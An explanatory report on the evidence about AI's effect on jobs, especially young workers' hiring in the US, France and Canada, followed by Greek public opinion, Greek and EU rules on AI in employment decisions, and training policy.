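All three compare 2026 with the period around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the United States and France, young people in exposed occupations did much worse than others, but in Canada they did slightly better.

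#### The United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists ranked occupations by exposure, using ratings of how far AI could help with each task, and divided them into five groups. The first row of the table compares the two most exposed groups with the other three. From it they calculate how far employment in the exposed occupations has fallen behind:

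0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

The American study doesn't support the view that AI has already caused a general loss of jobs. The 19% is a gap in young people's employment between two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 young people work in offices and 1,000 in shops. If 100 of the office workers had taken shop jobs instead, there would be 900 in offices and 1,100 in shops. The gap would be 18%, although all 2,000 would have work. Such moves can't explain the whole gap in the real data, because total employment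 fell by about 2% among people aged 22 to 25 while it grew in every older age group.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is good at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but worse at replacing what people learn from years of practice.

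Critics have offered other explanations for the original findings. Economists at Google attributed them to higher interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) examined whether remote work puts firms off hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they allowed for both factors, and when they excluded technology firms. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is good evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

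Education is a bigger problem for the study. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education levels in each occupation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a general downturn for graduates would look like an effect of AI. But AI could also have caused that downturn, in which case accounting for education would hide part of its effect. The occupations had also begun to diverge somewhat before ChatGPT's release, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The three economists call their results descriptive and do not present them as an estimate of what AI caused.

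Fear of AI may contribute to the gap. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) retells press reports about North Americans who left office careers they expected AI to ruin, including a software engineer who joined the police. If enough young people avoid exposed occupations for that reason, employment in those occupations falls before AI has replaced anyone. A few interviews can't show how common this is.

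Other American data show a pattern similar to that in the payroll records. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. This supports the idea that AI may move some young people into worse jobs without leaving them unemployed.

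Applying the American gap to Greece would be risky. The ADP sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and underrepresents hotels, restaurants and shops, but these kinds of firms provide a large share of Greek jobs.

#### France

The French researchers combined records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. A language model rated how well AI could perform the tasks in each occupation. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed to AI. In highly exposed occupations, firms now hire about 75,000 fewer people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts each year, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

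AI isn't responsible for all 75,000, since hiring also fell by 7.5% in the least exposed occupations. If hiring in the most exposed occupations would have fallen by the same percentage without AI, that leaves 20.5 of the 28 percentage points, or about 55,000 hires a year. Attributing all of those to AI assumes that nothing else reduced hiring more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

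Young people in exposed occupations also left permanent jobs 23% less often, compared with 6% less often in the least exposed occupations. Suppose a group of firms has 1,000 young employees and in a normal year hires 200 and loses 200. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, the firms hire 144 and lose 154. They end the year with ten fewer young employees, a drop of 1%, even though hiring fell by more than a quarter.

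This makes cause and effect difficult to separate. Firms may have stopped hiring because of AI, and their employees may have stayed because they had no other jobs to move to. Or people may have become more cautious about changing jobs for other reasons, which left fewer vacancies. Bergeaud and colleagues found that firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment. The French data are therefore evidence that it has become harder for young people to get hired, but not that there has been a net loss of jobs.

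In a survey of firms in twelve euro area countries, heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect more employment growth (Banque de France, May 2026). AI may help these firms grow, but firms that are already growing may have more money to spend on AI.

#### Canada

Statistics Canada examined workers aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had led to substantially less hiring or more people leaving their jobs. Both rates were generally within their historical range or continued earlier trends. Co-author Tahsin Mehdi pointed out that youth hiring had fallen across the economy, including in jobs that AI hardly affects, and listed American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth as other influences.

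The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from above 5% around 2020 and 2021 to 2.5% in 2022 and 1.9% in 2026. Most of the fall happened before ChatGPT existed. A comparison that starts in 2022 leaves that part out and makes the decline look like an effect of AI. Mehdi thinks that firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then adjusted.

The Canadian result is a good reason not to assume that the American and French findings hold everywhere. But it doesn't prove that AI has had no effect in Canada. If immigration and tariffs hit low-exposure jobs particularly hard, they could hide an effect of AI on more exposed jobs. The Canadian group also starts at age 15, so it includes many teenagers with part-time jobs, while the American study covers only full-time workers in their early twenties.

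An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work. Both findings can be true if people who already work in those occupations keep their jobs.

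### The missing white-collar jobs

In autumn 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour market research group, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The institute attributes the gap to hires that firms never made and names AI as a possible cause.

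If white-collar employment was on its trend in April 2023, 700,000 of the 1.5 million "missing" jobs are a real fall in employment, and the other 800,000 are jobs that would exist if the old growth had continued. The second figure depends entirely on the trend, and there is no particular reason to expect that growth to have continued at the same speed, since before the pandemic interest rates were very low and technology firms were expanding fast. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are likelier causes of the early part of the decline. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part, but a comparison with a trend can't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

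An estimate by *The Economist* points in the opposite direction. According to SmarterArticles, the magazine calculated in September that AI had created roughly one million American jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it, for an apparent net gain of 800,000. But the layoff figure excludes people whom firms would have hired without AI, and the American and French studies suggest that reduced hiring accounts for most of the job losses. If AI were responsible for more than 800,000 of the missing white-collar jobs, not counting those already included in the layoffs, the overall effect would be a net loss.

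### The World Economic Forum's forecast

Optimists often cite the World Economic Forum, which forecast in January 2025 that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, a net increase of 78 million. Protothema wrote that AI is expected to create the 170 million and displace the 92 million. This is wrong. The totals in the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* also include the effects of the green transition, ageing populations, the cost of living and several other changes. The report attributes only a small part to AI and information processing:

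| Forecast for 2025–2030 | All causes | AI and information processing |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs created | 170 million | 11 million |
| Jobs displaced | 92 million | 9 million |
| Net effect | +78 million | +2 million |

AI thus accounts for about 6% of the jobs created and 10% of those displaced. The 170 million new jobs equal 14% of the jobs the Forum covers, so it must cover about 1.2 billion, or roughly a third of the world's workers. A net gain of 2 million in 1.2 billion is less than 0.2%. In a country with 4.3 million jobs, the same rate would add about 7,000.

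With a net figure this small, it is very uncertain whether AI will add or remove jobs overall. The forecast would show a net loss if AI displaced 12 million jobs instead of 9 million. The figures also rest on plans that large employers reported to the Forum before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Nearly all of the 78 million comes from causes other than AI, so the forecast gives little reason to think that the three in four Greeks are wrong about AI.

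### Why the evidence so far can't settle the question

Employment figures reflect only the AI that firms were using when statisticians collected the data, and firms often take years to change how they work. DG Trésor notes that firms have adopted AI only modestly so far. AI changes much faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a set of software engineering problems of which AI solved 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, and systems have improved a great deal since. A study of hiring up to the middle of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what current AI will do once firms have learned to use it, and even weaker evidence of what the AI of 2030 will do.

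The effects may also come in stages. Simon Bunel, one of the researchers behind the French study, took part in a French National Assembly hearing on AI and employment in April. The record of the hearing, *Compte rendu n° 62* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), includes the argument that firms first limit new hires while a technology is immature, and that larger effects may follow. On that view, the fall in youth hiring is an early stage of a wider loss, but today's figures would look the same if it were only a temporary adjustment.

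Forecasters disagree mainly about whether the future will resemble the past. *Workforce in motion* (2026), a report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues for the consulting firm McKinsey, is among the optimistic forecasts. It concludes that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, it estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to move to new jobs, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. History supports the optimists, since earlier waves of technology eliminated many occupations without causing permanent mass unemployment.

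The best-known pessimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) mentions this forecast. To halve in five years, the number of jobs would have to fall by about 13% a year. Employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 11% in three and a half years, or about 3% a year. At that pace, it would take more than twenty years to halve.

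The data so far therefore don't show Amodei's forecast coming true. But Amodei expects AI to become much more capable, so the forecast doesn't depend on the current pace continuing. The extra work a firm needs to keep its staff rises steeply with the hours AI saves. A firm that saves 20% of its hours needs 25% more work, which it might find, but one that saves 80% needs five times as much work as before. AI could also perform many of the new tasks. The pessimists' case is strongest on this point, because no earlier technology, including the steam engine and the spreadsheet, could do most of the work it created.

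If the pessimists are right, the gap among young Americans should spread to workers in their thirties and forties, and total employment in exposed occupations should start to fall even as the firms concerned produce more. If the optimists are right, the gap should stop widening as firms find new work for beginners. In June 2026 experienced workers were still doing well, but the gap among the young was wider than a year earlier.

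## What rules and training do Greeks want, and what exists?

Most Greeks want strict rules for AI and want jobs protected from it. Greek and EU law regulates how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people, but it doesn't stop them from replacing people with AI. The government mainly offers training, and there is little evidence yet that training in AI skills saves jobs.

Most evidence of public opinion on these remedies comes from the May poll. Cretalive reported that few workers in the October poll felt well prepared for changes in their work, but no October results on training, employers' duties or state support seem to be public.

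### What people asked for in May

Metron Analysis read out pairs of opposing views and asked people which one they agreed with more. According to diaNEOsis's May report, 81.5% chose the view that AI needs very strict regulation to protect citizens, while 17.5% preferred less strict regulation to avoid hindering innovation. Metron Analysis put the question only to people who knew or had heard of AI, so the 81.5% is about 78% of the whole sample.

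diaNEOsis describes this majority as favouring "stricter" regulation, but the question didn't mention the existing rules or offer the option of keeping them. Someone who thinks that EU law is already very strict, and is content with it, would have given the same answer as someone who wants much tougher laws.

In a second pair of options, about work, 75.4% wanted to protect people's jobs, even if that meant not using AI's full capabilities, and 22.8% wanted to use AI to raise productivity, even if that meant losing jobs. Since 81.5% chose strict regulation, at least 56.9% must have chosen both that and protecting jobs (81.5 + 75.4 − 100). The poll's brochure reports that three in four find it urgent to protect jobs, although respondents were not asked about urgency.

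The question also made protecting jobs seem to have little downside, because "not using AI's full capabilities" doesn't obviously hurt anyone, while losing jobs clearly does. Fewer people would probably have chosen protection if the question had mentioned slower wage growth or Greek firms losing customers to foreign rivals.

| May 2026, people who knew or had heard of AI | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
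| Very or extremely worried that AI will cost jobs | 69% | 87% |
| Protect jobs, even if AI isn't fully used | 72% | 85% |
| AI needs very strict regulation | 81% | 84% |
| Citizens need better education in using AI | 89% | 88% |

AI users were 17 points less worried about jobs than non-users, but almost as likely to want very strict regulation. So support for regulation can't come mainly from unfamiliarity with AI, or from fear for jobs alone. Respondents worried even more about false information than about job losses.

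In the poll, 54% of respondents would allow the use of AI to evaluate workers under conditions, 38% would ban it completely and only 7% would allow it freely. Of the nine uses in the poll, only medical diagnosis in place of a doctor had more support for a ban.

In the poll, 61.5% of respondents named national governments as best placed to protect citizens and 29.9% named the EU, although the most detailed rules on AI come from the EU. Respondents could choose up to two answers. Only 1.4% named employers and their organisations, and trade unions weren't on the list. The question was about citizens in general, so the 1.4% doesn't mean that Greeks see no role for employers at work.

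In the poll, 88.8% of respondents supported better education in using AI, the most popular of nine protective measures. People could agree with as many measures as they liked, and eight had at least 80% support. None of the nine offered retraining or income support to people who lose their jobs, or required employers to provide either.

### The rules on AI in decisions about workers

Greece's first law on AI, Law 4961/2022, requires private employers to tell the employees or applicants concerned before first using an AI system that affects decisions on hiring, working conditions or evaluation. Employers must also tell them which parameters the decision is based on. For example, if a hotel chain uses software that ranks 200 applicants and rejects 180 before anyone reads a CV, it must inform the applicants and explain what the software takes into account, such as languages or years of experience.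 The chain may still reject the 180 applicants once it has informed them.

The law also provides for algorithm impact assessments, a register of AI systems and a national AI observatory, according to diaNEOsis's July brochure. The EU's data protection regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines.

The EU AI Act goes further and classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. Employers that use such a system must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its records, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. Systems that do only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting documents, are exempt unless they build profiles of people.

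| Rule | What employers must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Law 4961/2022 | Tell workers and applicants about AI in decisions about them | 2023 |
| AI Act, banned practices | Not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversee the system, keep records, inform workers | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, 2 December 2027 after the postponement |

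The brochure gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the Act, but Greek employers don't have to follow the hiring rules yet, provided that an amendment postponing them took effect before August, as planned. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to make the Act less burdensome. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027. The Commission also proposed to weaken the duty to train staff, by asking governments to encourage such training instead.

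All these rules govern how employers use AI to manage workers, but they do not prevent job losses. If an accounting office buys invoice-reading software and then dismisses four of its ten bookkeepers, neither Law 4961/2022 nor the high-risk rules prohibit the dismissals, because the software made no decision about a worker. The rules would apply only if the owner also used AI to choose which four to dismiss.

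General employment law offers limited protection. A Greek firm with 20 to 150 employees must consult staff representatives if it wants to dismiss more than six people in a month. A firm with 100 employees could therefore dismiss six a month, or 72 in a year, with severance pay but without consultation. The ten-person accountant's office is too small for the rule to apply. No rule protects people whom a firm decides not to hire, and AI's effects on young workers seem to be showing up first in reduced hiring.

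### diaNEOsis's study of ethical and lawful AI

In July diaNEOsis published a long study of AI ethics and law, *[Πώς] μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να είναι ηθική και σύννομη;* (Mitrou and colleagues, 2026) ("[How] can artificial intelligence be ethical and lawful?"). Lilian Mitrou, a lawyer and professor at the University of the Aegean, coordinated 14 contributors. They include a special adviser on AI to the digital governance ministry, as well as Vogiatzis and Tsekeris, who wrote essays on the polls.

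Its chapter on work covers algorithmic management, the use of software to do part of a manager's job. Naftemporiki's *AI reshapes workplace, raising questions over algorithmic power and workers’ rights* reports the study's warning that AI could make it harder to get a job, make work more intense and reduce human involvement in hiring, evaluation and dismissal. Work could become more intense without any manager deciding that everyone should work faster. Suppose a call centre's software sets each month's target at the previous month's average number of calls. The slower workers speed up to reach it, which raises the average and therefore the next target.

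The study recommends keeping human judgement in decisions of fundamental importance and assessing each use of AI by its consequences. But a human check can easily become a formality. The brochure describes "automation bias", the tendency to accept a system's recommendation because the system seems more reliable or because there is no time to check. A personnel manager with four hours to confirm the hotel chain's 180 rejections has 80 seconds for each. To check them meaningfully, the manager needs enough time and the authority to overrule the software.

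The contributors differ in emphasis on job losses. Naftemporiki reported that Vogiatzis wants to keep protecting employment and the central role of human labour in production, and calls for broad social dialogue. Kleio Sgouropoulou, a professor of computer engineering at the University of West Attica, argues in the brochure that policy should move from protecting jobs to protecting workers and their ability to adapt. Sgouropoulou also wants workers to take an active part in introducing AI, since they will accept it more readily if it relieves them of repetitive tasks without threatening their livelihoods.

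Three in four people in the May poll chose to protect jobs, but the poll didn't offer Sgouropoulou's alternative. The argument for it is that a firm forced to keep staff it no longer needs may lose business and eventually close, whereas a worker with new skills can move to another job. But this works only if there are other jobs and training gets people into them. A 58-year-old bookkeeper in a small town may reasonably prefer protection for their current job.

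### Training in AI skills

Greece's 2021 digital strategy already included digital skills training, Eteron notes. The country aims for 80% of adults to have basic digital skills by 2030. Among people aged 16 to 24 the share is already 88%, against an EU average of 71%, according to diaNEOsis, so most of the remaining work is with older people. Reaching the target may do little for job security, because AI may still take over the work of people who have basic digital skills, such as a bookkeeper who can send email and use a spreadsheet.

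The public employment service, DYPA, runs courses for workers and the unemployed, many with EU money. Greece's EU-funded recovery plan aimed to train about half a million people, mainly in digital and green skills. There don't seem to be separate figures available for how many people were trained in AI or how much was spent on it. The AI Factory that Greece is setting up with EU support is mainly meant to give companies and researchers computing power and expertise, so few bookkeepers will benefit directly.

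Employers can pay for courses through a fund to which they contribute 0.24% of pay, or €2,400 a year for a firm with a wage bill of €1 million. In EU surveys for 2015 and 2020, only around one in five Greek firms with ten or more employees had provided any training, compared with about seven in ten across the EU. MARC's finding that organised training lags behind the use of AI, reported by The Paper, is consistent with these figures.

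There seems to be no good study of whether AI courses help Greeks keep or find work. The number of trainees who find a job can't answer the question, because some would have found one anyway. Suppose 1,000 unemployed people take a course that costs €1,000 each, and 400 of them have a job a year later. If 370 of a similar group without the course also have one, the course added 30 jobs:

cost per additional job = €1,000,000 / (400 − 370) ≈ €33,000

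A ministry could truthfully announce that 40% of the trainees found work, although the course made a difference to only 3%.

Research on earlier programmes is moderately encouraging. In 2018, the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of programmes for job seekers. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year but a larger one after two or three years, especially if they built up skills. AI makes this delay a bigger problem, because a course designed in 2026 may teach people tasks that AI can do alone by 2029.

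### Government, unions and employers

The Greek government has mostly treated AI as an opportunity for growth and training as the way to protect workers. This is reasonable if the new jobs exist and people lack the skills for them. But training doesn't create vacancies, so if firms stop hiring junior accountants, a certificate in AI may help one applicant get ahead of another without changing how many get hired. The quality of training is also a concern. In April 2020 the government cancelled an online training scheme for self-employed professionals after trainees found garbled, apparently machine-translated course material, and it paid them the support directly.

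GSEE, the main confederation of private-sector unions, wants a shorter working week without loss of pay and stronger collective agreements. If AI saves 12.5% of an office's hours, cutting the week from 40 hours to 35 could spread the remaining work so that everyone keeps their job. But the firm then pays the same wages for the same output, plus the cost of the AI, so it has little reason to buy it. In firms where AI saves no time, the same cut raises the cost of an hour's work by 14% (40/35 ≈ 1.14), which makes replacing people more attractive. Unions could avoid that increase by negotiating shorter hours only where AI has saved time, but many small Greek firms have no union to negotiate with.

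Employers' associations, including SEV, which represents many of the larger companies, emphasise skill shortages and want less bureaucracy. Small firms have a point about bureaucracy, since a shop with eight employees can't afford a lawyer to assess its scheduling software. The main weakness of the employers' case is that a firm that pays to train someone may lose them to a competitor, so each firm has a reason to wait for others to do the training, even when all of them complain of a shortage. Leaving training to employers would probably produce too little of it, especially for the workers they expect to replace.
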